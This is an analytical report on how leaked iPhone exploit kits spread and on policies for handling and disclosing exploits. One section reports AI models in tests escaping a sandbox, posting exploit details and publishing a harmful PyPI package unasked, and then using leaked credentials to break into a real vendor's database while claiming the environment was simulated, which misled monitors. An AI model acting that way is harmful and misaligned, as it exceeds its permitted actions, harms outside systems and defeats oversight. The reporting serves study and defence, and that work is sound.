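There is good evidence that TA446 adopted the kit, but none that it did any damage with it. A sample of the loader pointed to one of the group's own domains, which was serving parts of DarkSword. However, Proofpoint's automated system received only a harmless PDF, probably because the server sent the exploits only to iPhones. Nobody saw the components the attack needs to break out of the browser's sandbox and reach the rest of the phone. Proofpoint blocked the messages to its own customers, and it is not known whether the attack compromised anyone else's phone.

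By July the kit had reached people with no visible connection to a state. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed servers, counted at least seven unrelated operators, and probably eight, in *What Is DarkSword?* (2026). The latest, a Chinese-speaking operator, ran well over a hundred websites, most of them behind fake sign-in pages for Amazon's cloud service. On 30 July Censys saw signs of DarkSword on 27 servers and 180 websites. It published the report on 31 July, a little over four months after the leak, according to The Hacker News (2026).

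Censys had good evidence for its claim that this operator ran the leaked kit rather than a similar one it had written. In April it had fetched the core files from 100 of the websites and compared them. Six of the 18 files, including the main data-stealing program, were identical wherever they appeared, and the Russian comments from the leaked source were still there. The files that match the attack to the phone's version of iOS varied most, with as many as 14 builds of a single file.

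Of the 100 sites in the April scan, 49 were lure pages that served none of the known exploit files when Censys checked. Two standard set-ups accounted for 63 of the 100, and Censys took this to mean one operator working at scale rather than many imitators. The July total is too low in one respect, because the operator put up new servers faster than Censys could label them.

Someone was running both Coruna and DarkSword from control panels on a single server in Singapore, which also had two other consoles for managing attacks. The two kits came from different makers and together covered most versions of iOS from 13.0 to 18.7. Censys had not seen a server like this before, and it was gone by the end of the month.

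Reports of new uses continued in the autumn. In August iVerify examined the infected iPhone of a bank employee and found a payload that nobody had described before, which it named P7. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Gefahr für iPhones*, notes that P7 relied on no new vulnerabilities. It improved on GHOSTBLADE in what it could do after the break-in. Google had described GHOSTBLADE as a tool that stole data once and could not load extra modules or keep running. Jungco (2026), in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*, reports that P7 could steal passwords and wallet data and also take remote commands.

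On 1 October, *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a page that offered preorders of a new iPhone and tried DarkSword on visitors who hadn't updated their iPhones. On 6 November, the security firm CertiK was still warning owners of unpatched iPhones about the kit, according to *DarkSword Exploit Puts Wallet Credentials on Unpatched iPhones at Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these reports proves that the attackers downloaded their copy from GitHub, although they could have done so after March.

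Weaker evidence suggests that somebody has extended the kit. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) covers a toolkit whose sellers or authors advertise that it works from iOS 13 onward. The analysis found usable routes only for iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and 26.0 to 26.1. The second range would be new for DarkSword, but the evidence for it comes from reading the code, not from an infected phone. The gap between the advertised range and the analysis is also a reason to distrust the other claims made for the toolkit.

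### What changed as the kits changed hands

Both kits were used against broader groups of targets over time. Coruna was used first against targets chosen by one surveillance customer, then against selected visitors to Ukrainian websites, and finally against anyone who opened a fake finance page on an iPhone. DarkSword was used first in a handful of campaigns in four countries and later on fake preorder pages.

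One explanation is economic. While the phone's maker doesn't know about a flaw, every use of the exploit risks revealing it, so the holder has a reason to use the exploit sparingly. Once the flaw is patched, that reason is gone and fewer and fewer phones remain vulnerable, so the way to make money from the exploit is to attack as many of them as possible soon.

This doesn't explain everything. The surveillance customer was still using Coruna on only a few people 13 months after Apple fixed the flaw, presumably because it had no interest in anyone else. Who gets the kit next seems to matter more than its age, because criminals are interested in nearly everyone.

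A kit can also have several users at once. By December 2025, at least three groups were using DarkSword, and UNC6353 was still using it in March. Because sellers keep the original file when they sell a copy, no one can recall an exploit the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car, and the number of holders tends to grow.

Once several groups hold an exploit kit, its secrecy depends on the least careful of them, however good the original developer's security may have been. PARS Defense encrypted its copy, but UNC6353 left the code readable on Ukrainian websites, and UNC6691 published Coruna's debug version.

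Later users mostly kept the exploits, which are the hard part, and changed the payload. UNC6691 added a program to Coruna that empties cryptocurrency wallets, and someone added the P7 payload to DarkSword. The operator that Censys tracked kept the leaked payload and seems to have worked mainly on websites and version support. A buyer who can't write a new payload therefore still gets a working attack.

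These attacks kept working because people were still running old software. UNC6691 was infecting phones with Coruna nearly two years after Apple had fixed the last of the browser flaws the kit exploits. Cole told CyberScoop that some iPhone owners put off updating because they disliked the look of iOS 26 or were wary of its built-in AI. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in the same article that telling people to patch is easier than getting them to do it.

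### How far this applies to AI-written exploits

People probably wrote most of the Coruna and DarkSword kits. Coruna's exploits cover versions of iOS up to December 2023, and some of DarkSword's files refer to iOS versions from the first half of 2024. Even in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always failed to turn known Firefox flaws into exploits, so it would be very surprising if a model had produced a complete iPhone exploit chain two years earlier.

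Signs of AI use do appear in the parts that later users added. Google noticed comments in UNC6691's wallet-stealing payload, some with emoji, that looked written by a language model. Lookout saw similar signs in some of DarkSword's data-stealing code and on the server page that received the stolen files. It suggested that UNC6353 may have used AI to add features to a kit it had bought. Style is weak evidence, since people use emoji too, but it fits Cole's remark that AI has made resold exploits easier to customise. Easier customisation would remove one of the few remaining limits on unskilled buyers.

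The two cases show how exploit files spread after a leak, which shouldn't depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote them. A phone with a vulnerable browser will run the file either way, and a web page containing it is just as easy to save.

Coruna and DarkSword are a worse guide to how often AI-written exploits will escape and what will happen once they do. Both kits were finished products. They recognised the phone, chose the right exploit and delivered it, and DarkSword also came with a payload. Most of the files that Mythos Preview wrote in its Firefox test were far from finished, and a thief would have a lot of work left to do. The model's complete browser chains are closer to what UNC6353 was using.

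Price may also affect how exploits spread. iPhone exploit chains have been expensive enough to support a resale market, and a seller who wants to sell one again has some reason to keep it off GitHub. If a model can write an exploit overnight for the cost of the computing, the exploit's owner has less to lose by being careless with it, and criminals have less reason to buy a used one.

The sample is biased toward leaked exploits whose use was detected, and nobody can correct for that. Researchers know about Coruna and DarkSword because somebody used them on public websites and got caught. The record would not include an exploit that a thief stole and used quietly against a few people, or the many stolen or mislaid files that nobody ever used.

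So far there is one case of criminals having an AI-written exploit, and it differs from the leaked exploit kits. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. The group planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have found the exploit in time to prevent this. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the exploit leaked from an approved user of a restricted model, and the criminals seem to have had it made for themselves.

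## Handling rules for people and systems that hold exploits

Testers, software makers and AI developers have good reasons to keep exploits, and each can take the usual simple precautions to lower the chance that one of theirs ends up in a kit like Coruna. A tester with an exploit for an out-of-date phone can keep it on a machine with no internet connection. The tester's employer can name the few people who may open the file and log every copy. Before anyone sends the file outside the company, a second person can check how much of it the recipient needs. The browser's maker, for instance, has to reproduce the flaw but can usually do that without code that takes over the whole phone. When the work is finished, someone deletes the file and its backups.

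The sender can also attach a label. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. RED means that only the named recipients may see the material. AMBER means they may also share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community, and CLEAR allows sharing with anyone. The label shows what the sender expects, but it doesn't technically prevent a dishonest recipient from forwarding the file.

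### What Anthropic has published

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model and generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch comes out. The policy has no rules about where staff store exploits, who may copy them or when to delete them.

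Anthropic may well have internal rules on all of this. A developer has some reason not to describe its storage in detail, since thieves could read that too. But it could safely publish how many people can open the files and how long it keeps them. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it protects the files without those facts.

Anthropic has a lot to protect. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, leaving nearly 4,500 with no known fix (Anthropic, 2026). Presumably only some of these have a working exploit, and some are no longer secret because Anthropic publishes a flaw's details once its disclosure period ends.

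The outside firms that check Claude's findings also notify the maintainers, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Even perfect rules at Anthropic would therefore cover only part of the route from Claude to the maintainers.

### Peter Williams and the leak investigation

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Trenchant's products were meant only for the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

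Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, who agreed to pay for each initial sale and then periodically for follow-on support. The US attorney put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, along with a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors said he had earned $1.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*, so the $4 million probably includes promised payments that he never received.

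Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he seems to have made. That estimate covers only the contractor's loss. The US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to "millions of digital devices", which describes their capability rather than their actual use.

Trenchant noticed that something was wrong, but Williams himself was in charge of the investigation (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He fired another researcher, reportedly for helping to leak exploits for the Chrome browser. The researcher told TechCrunch that he was "a scapegoat", and said that he worked on iPhones and didn't have access to the Chrome material.

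If the researcher was right, Trenchant did restrict what its staff could see, and the restriction was effective against him. It did not stop the general manager, Williams, who prosecutors say used his own access to take the material. A list of approved holders doesn't prevent theft by someone on the list. A log of copies might have exposed Williams, but only if someone he didn't manage had been reading it. A company could send its logs to someone outside the chain of command, or require two people to approve every copy, so that even its most senior manager would need an accomplice to steal material.

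Nobody has accused L3Harris or Trenchant of wrongdoing in the criminal case. The US Treasury sanctioned the apparent buyer, Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing. Uren expects governments to keep buying exploits from private companies and to demand stricter staff vetting. He accepts that some secrets will leak wherever people do the work.

Williams had to steal from a small stock of very expensive exploits. A firm with Red Team Access to Claude may have 75 people who can each produce new ones, so it has no single store to guard. But a dishonest employee who asks the model for an exploit leaves a record with Anthropic, which a manager at the firm would find much harder to suppress than a record kept at the firm.

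### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms technical details of flaws, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Before MAPP, antivirus makers had to start work when the patches came out, at the same time as attackers, who study the patches to work out what the flaws were. The program relies on the firms' discretion, and each firm signs a non-disclosure agreement.

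On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Yunsun Wee, a director at Microsoft, wrote that the details of the code appeared to match what the company had given its MAPP partners (Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*).

Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in the public file, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. He had given that code to the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. The Initiative quickly denied leaking it, which left Microsoft as the likely source. The file also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team.

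These clues pointed to Microsoft and the companies it shared with, but they weren't enough to identify a single partner. In May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security vendor, for breaching its agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft wouldn't say how it had found DPTech or exactly what DPTech had done.

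That March, the leak appeared to have done limited damage. A patch was already out, and Microsoft knew of no public code that did more than crash a machine. But Microsoft took about seven weeks to publicly resolve the breach, and expelling DPTech did not remove the copies already online.

Later suspicions involved far more serious attacks. In 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to compromise tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft reportedly suspected that a Chinese MAPP member had been a source, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). (FDD is a Washington think tank that wants other US technology companies to shut Chinese firms out of similar programmes.)

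In 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and compromised at least half a dozen US government agencies. Microsoft had notified MAPP members of the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the attacks began on 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to create the exploits (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*).

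The dates fit a leak, but they also fit attackers who found the flaw themselves. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft investigated a possible leak and then curtailed Chinese companies' access. Windows Central writes that Microsoft "evidently found some" leaks, and FDD says the decision appears to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. Both claims go too far, because a company that only feared a leak might well have made the same change. China's embassy in Washington said it opposes hacking and objected to "smears".

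The restriction applies to firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. China has such a rule, and a firm there could face a choice between breaking its promise to Microsoft and breaking the law. Microsoft stopped giving these firms proof-of-concept code and offered a more general written description instead. Microsoft now sorts all its partners into tiers:

| MAPP tier | Notice before the monthly update | Who it is for |
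|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without proof-of-concept code | Partners under mandatory-disclosure laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New partners with no such obligation |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft has reduced what Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies receive, but it still lists them as partners. Sharing less with partners is a better response than asking them to sign another non-disclosure agreement.

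Telling partners about a flaw only six hours before the patch limits the harm even if a partner is dishonest or its government demands the information, because the patch is public by the end of the day. In 2025, by contrast, partners first heard about the SharePoint flaw two weeks before the July update. However, the shorter notice makes the restricted firms' security software less likely to be ready in time to protect their customers.

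Microsoft also refuses firms that make or sell attack tools, including tools for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that companies commission to check their own security). Anthropic can't copy that rule for its Red Team tier because the tier exists for this kind of work.

### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

At first, partners in Project Glasswing could not share Mythos Preview's findings outside the programme. According to Quartz, the partners themselves had pushed for this restriction because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target them if their involvement became known.

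The terms also kept warnings from people who needed them. A bank might learn of a flaw in software that hundreds of smaller banks used, but have no right to tell them. In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

Tech Brew reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about looser terms the week before. Partners may now say that they take part, and they may share findings, tools, best practices and code at their own discretion. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public among the permitted recipients. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which means allowing reasonable time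 for a patch and withholding detail that would help an attacker.

Loosening the terms was probably right, because a warning shared only among fifty large organisations does little for everyone else who runs the same software. But the new terms let partners share exploit code as well as warnings, and the limit is a professional norm that each partner interprets for itself. A regional bank needs to know which product is vulnerable and how to protect it, but it rarely needs a working exploit. A rule that treated warnings and exploits separately would therefore lose very little of the benefit of sharing.

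### Files that models published themselves

Handling rules usually assume that a person decides to send a file. In 2026, Anthropic's models twice posted exploit material on public sites without being asked.

The earlier case involved a test version of Mythos Preview. Researchers asked it to try to break out of a secure environment and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It succeeded, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The model also posted details of its exploit on several websites without being asked. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, calls the sites "hard-to-find, but technically public-facing".

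In the later case, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, during a cybersecurity test built by an outside company. Anthropic found that fifteen systems outside the test installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security vendor's database. The test's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

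Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed this on 30 July, together with two other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In September Anthropic withdrew its initial explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

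Keeping records of these tests achieved little until someone searched them thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of them. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

Automated review can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. They would have missed the PyPI upload, because Mythos 5's claims that nothing was real misled the monitor too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

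Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and changed its rules before resuming them, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to several practices:

- They run tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
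- They state in each prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment.
- They monitor the model continuously, and end the run if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally and was preparing a companion set for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

Isolation is the most reliable of these changes. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Training has helped less so far. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still did so about 30% of the time. Non-disclosure agreements and sharing labels don't help here, so the file has to be kept where the model can't send it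 out.

### Hazardous protein data under tiered access

Biologists have tried a more formal way of sharing dangerous files. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that got past the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The researchers, from Microsoft and elsewhere, worked in confidence with those companies and others for ten months to improve the software, and published only after the fixes were in wide use.

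The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the unpublished data and code and controls who gets them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the arrangement. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software pipelines. Approved researchers sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

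Under the plan, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. The researchers have since used the arrangement again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), publishing their results openly and leaving the supplementary data with IBBIS.

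Exploits are harder to hold this way. A person who obtains a dangerous protein sequence still needs the DNA, and Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point, where a company can screen the order and refuse it. Someone who obtains an exploit can run it immediately, so if an approved researcher breaks the agreement, the only remaining barrier is whatever patches people have installed.

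Timing is also a problem, because a software maker needs the details of a flaw at once and a security firm in MAPP may have a day to use them to build protection, while a biologist who wants to replicate a study can wait for a committee. There are also thousands of flaws, each with its own maintainer, while IBBIS has a few datasets that interest a fairly small group of specialists.

Tiered access could still suit some exploit collections. Researchers who test AI models need sets of working exploits for flaws that vendors patched long ago, and they could wait a few weeks for a committee's approval. A committee would be much less useful for a new exploit whose target is still unpatched, because the people who most need to see it are those who must fix the flaw.

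## Delaying the release of exploit details

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw gives the details first to the people who must fix it, and later to everyone else. The finder can't take an exploit back after publishing it, so the publication date matters. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, both rewrote their publication schedules. They disagreed about whether to withhold details after a patch comes out.

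### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker then has a fixed period, often 90 days, to confirm the flaw and release a patch. Some finders wait a few weeks after the patch is released before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the deadline passes with no patch, the finder generally publishes anyway, because a maker who could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry.

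Delaying the release of exploit details depends largely on informal agreement. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends that volunteers who maintain software written in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, answer a report quickly even if they have nothing substantial to say yet. They also have to agree on embargo dates with the reporter themselves, because a private advisory on GitHub has no field for an embargo.

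A released patch may take a long time to reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products have not yet passed it on.

Withholding exploit details does little against attackers who read code changes in open-source software, because the fix is often visible before anyone announces the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) compared fix and disclosure dates for 26,803 vulnerabilities with patches on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers had committed the fix before the public disclosure, by a median of 18 days. Attackers' head start may be shorter than that, because a commit can carry an earlier date than the day its author made it public.

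### Anthropic's hash ledger

Long embargoes make a finder's claims hard to check, as happened with Anthropic's claims in April. The company partly addresses this with a public ledger of hash commitments.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. The same document always gives the same string, while changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, or write a second document that produces the same string.

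For each finding, Anthropic fills in a document with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It sorts the fields and strips out the spaces between them, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same characters. It then runs the document through a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the resulting hash. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic normally publishes the document too. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the published hash, and a match shows that Anthropic has not changed the document since it posted the hash.

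The document contains a hash of the proof-of-concept file instead of the file itself. Anthropic could therefore prove later which file it had held without ever publishing it.

Before the maintainer hears about a flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of bug only at the end. An attacker could in principle guess a document's text and check the guess against the hash, but these documents are so long and specific that the attacker would already need to know the finding word for word.

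A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it when it says it did. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Anyone who wants a firm date needs a saved copy of the page. The ledger also does not secure the exploits or show whether they have been stolen.

Anthropic gave these counts for 2 November 2026:

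| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of the reports and patched about 12%. The 12% is hard to interpret because some reports were only days old, and 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, so some may be false alarms that need no patch. The ledger also counts a patch once the project releases it, whether or not users have installed it.

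Outside firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had reported by that route. Some of these were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The disclosure deadline starts with the report, so bugs that are still waiting have no deadline.

### VulnCheck's complaints and what became of them

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity checked the ledger against Anthropic's rules about three weeks after it opened. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Ten findings were still secret after the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The ledger showed 27 fixed findings and had gained none since its launch. It also lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in April, the only flaw from that announcement with a public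 identification number.

Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself. In one passage, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but in another it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

The FreeBSD flaw is now on the list, and the number of fixes has risen from 27 to 629, but missed deadlines remain a problem. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports past its 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and did not say how many such reports there were. Zorz (2026) observed in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new 30-day deadline.

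Holding back the details of a serious unfixed flaw may well have been better for the software's users. But maintainers learn from experience whether disclosure deadlines are enforced, and Anthropic is about to set much shorter ones.

Anthropic's wording is still contradictory, though the numbers have changed. Anthropic now aims to share details "publicly with defenders" after 30 or 45 days or after a patch, whichever comes first, but it still generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Perhaps it means to publish a short warning on the day of the patch and the complete account a month later. That would be sensible, but Anthropic hasn't written it down, so maintainers have to guess how much it will publish on the day of the patch.

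### Two new policies in one week

Project Zero has changed its waiting period more than once. In 2020 it tried a rule called "Full 90", under which it published everything on day 90, even if the maker had fixed the bug on day 20 (Willis, 2020). A year later it switched to "90+30". If the maker met the deadline, Project Zero held back the technical details for another 30 days. Willis (2021) said this was to give users time to install the patch.

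On 13 November 2026 the team went back to Full 90 and announced two further cuts, which Silvanovich (2026) describes in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic announced its changes three days later.

| | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days now; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
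| Wait after a patch | 30 days, down from 45 | None, down from 30 |
| Extension | 14 days if the maker is making progress | None; the old grace period is gone |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Google's separate policy for such flaws |

Both teams shortened their deadlines for much the same reason. If one model can find a bug, another probably can too, and an attacker may be using that other model. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this rediscovery as models improve. Garrity had noticed signs of it in the ledger, where some patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. He pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also says that models can now help write the fixes.

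Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about withholding details once the patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch so fast that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model". On that view, withholding details for a month hides nothing from attackers and gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic waits so that users can install the fix before detailed exploit instructions are public. It may shorten the wait if the details are already out or would help defenders against attacks in progress, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

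Both teams may be right, but about different attackers. A capable group with a good model doesn't need the write-up, but the wait delays people who could run the leaked DarkSword files and could never have written them. As rebuilding an exploit from a patch becomes faster and cheaper, the wait holds back fewer people.

Publishing on a set date also spares Project Zero from arguing with each software maker about whether a bug counts as fixed. Those arguments have become unmanageable because the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. The team will still track fixes, but a fix no longer changes the publication date.

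Project Zero did not go straight to a 30-day deadline, because makers objected. They warned that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers and push engineers to fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones. Some makers might also decide that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

### The same flaw under both schedules

Suppose that a finder reports a serious flaw on 4 January 2027 and the maker patches it on 24 January, after 20 days. Under Anthropic's policy, the full technical details would follow around 23 February, 30 days after the patch. Project Zero would publish on 4 April, 90 days after the report. (This assumes that its 60-day rule applies only to reports made from 2 February. If it also applied to open reports, the date would be 5 March.)

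So Project Zero would publish 40 days later than Anthropic, even though Project Zero has abolished the waiting period and Anthropic has kept one. Users would have 70 days to install the patch before Project Zero published its details, and 30 days before Anthropic did.

The order reverses as Project Zero's deadline shrinks. If the deadline is X days and the patch arrives on day p, users have X − p days between the patch and the details. For a patch on day 20, that is 70 days under Full 90, 40 under Full 60 and 10 under Full 30. Anthropic's default stays at 30 days after the patch, so from January 2028, under Full 30, Project Zero will always give users less time than Anthropic does.

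If the maker has no patch, Anthropic's deadline would fall on 3 February, or 17 February with an extension, while Project Zero's would still be 4 April.

The two rules also give makers different incentives. Under Project Zero's rule, each day sooner that a maker releases a patch gives its users another day to update. Under Anthropic's, a maker who releases a patch on 2 February, a day before the deadline, delays the full details until 4 March, while one who misses the deadline may see them published with no patch available. Anthropic's rule therefore gives makers a strong reason to release something just in time, and less reason to release it early.

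### Whether publication brings attacks or faster patching

Evidence on what happens when someone publishes a working exploit would help settle the debate over delaying the release of exploit details. Most research has instead measured the effect of announcing a flaw.

In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), the secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. That was the largest increase, not a typical one, and it is weak evidence about ordinary flaws because attackers had already found all 18 worth using.

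Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. They found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the 2015 journal version, reported the same acceleration. People who find flaws often choose how to disclose them, so flaws disclosed in full may differ from the others in ways that also attract attackers. The result is reasonable support for the waiting period as it worked a decade ago, but the attackers in that study had no AI model to reconstruct what a limited disclosure left out.

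Householder and colleagues, whose study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91. People who publish an exploit therefore usually do so almost at once. A policy like Anthropic's affects only the finders who follow it.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from Project Glasswing. It compares 13 large firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not get it, and separately with 26 large firms from other countries. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, a drop of about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative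 to the 26 other firms.

Announcing many more flaws therefore didn't lead to more attacks, at least in the first few months. The most likely explanation, which Mosk shares, is that the model found flaws attackers had not yet discovered. The evidence is thin, though, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive. Attacks on Chinese products take much longer to come to light, and attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in the comparison within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. The study also covers disclosures, most of which don't include exploit code.

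Mosk also reports that attackers had exploited 221 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, and that 57% of the time they began on or before the day of disclosure. In those cases, withholding details after a patch could not have prevented the first attacks, but it could have limited how many attackers joined in.

None of these studies measured whether publishing an exploit makes people install patches sooner, which is the main benefit that supporters of publication claim. Mosk found that vendors and Linux distributors fixed flaws as quickly as before, but could not see when users installed the fixes.

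More reliable answers will require better records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7%. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when exploits were published, because one data collector had confused the two. A researcher who missed that error could easily have concluded that attacks start as soon as exploit code is published.

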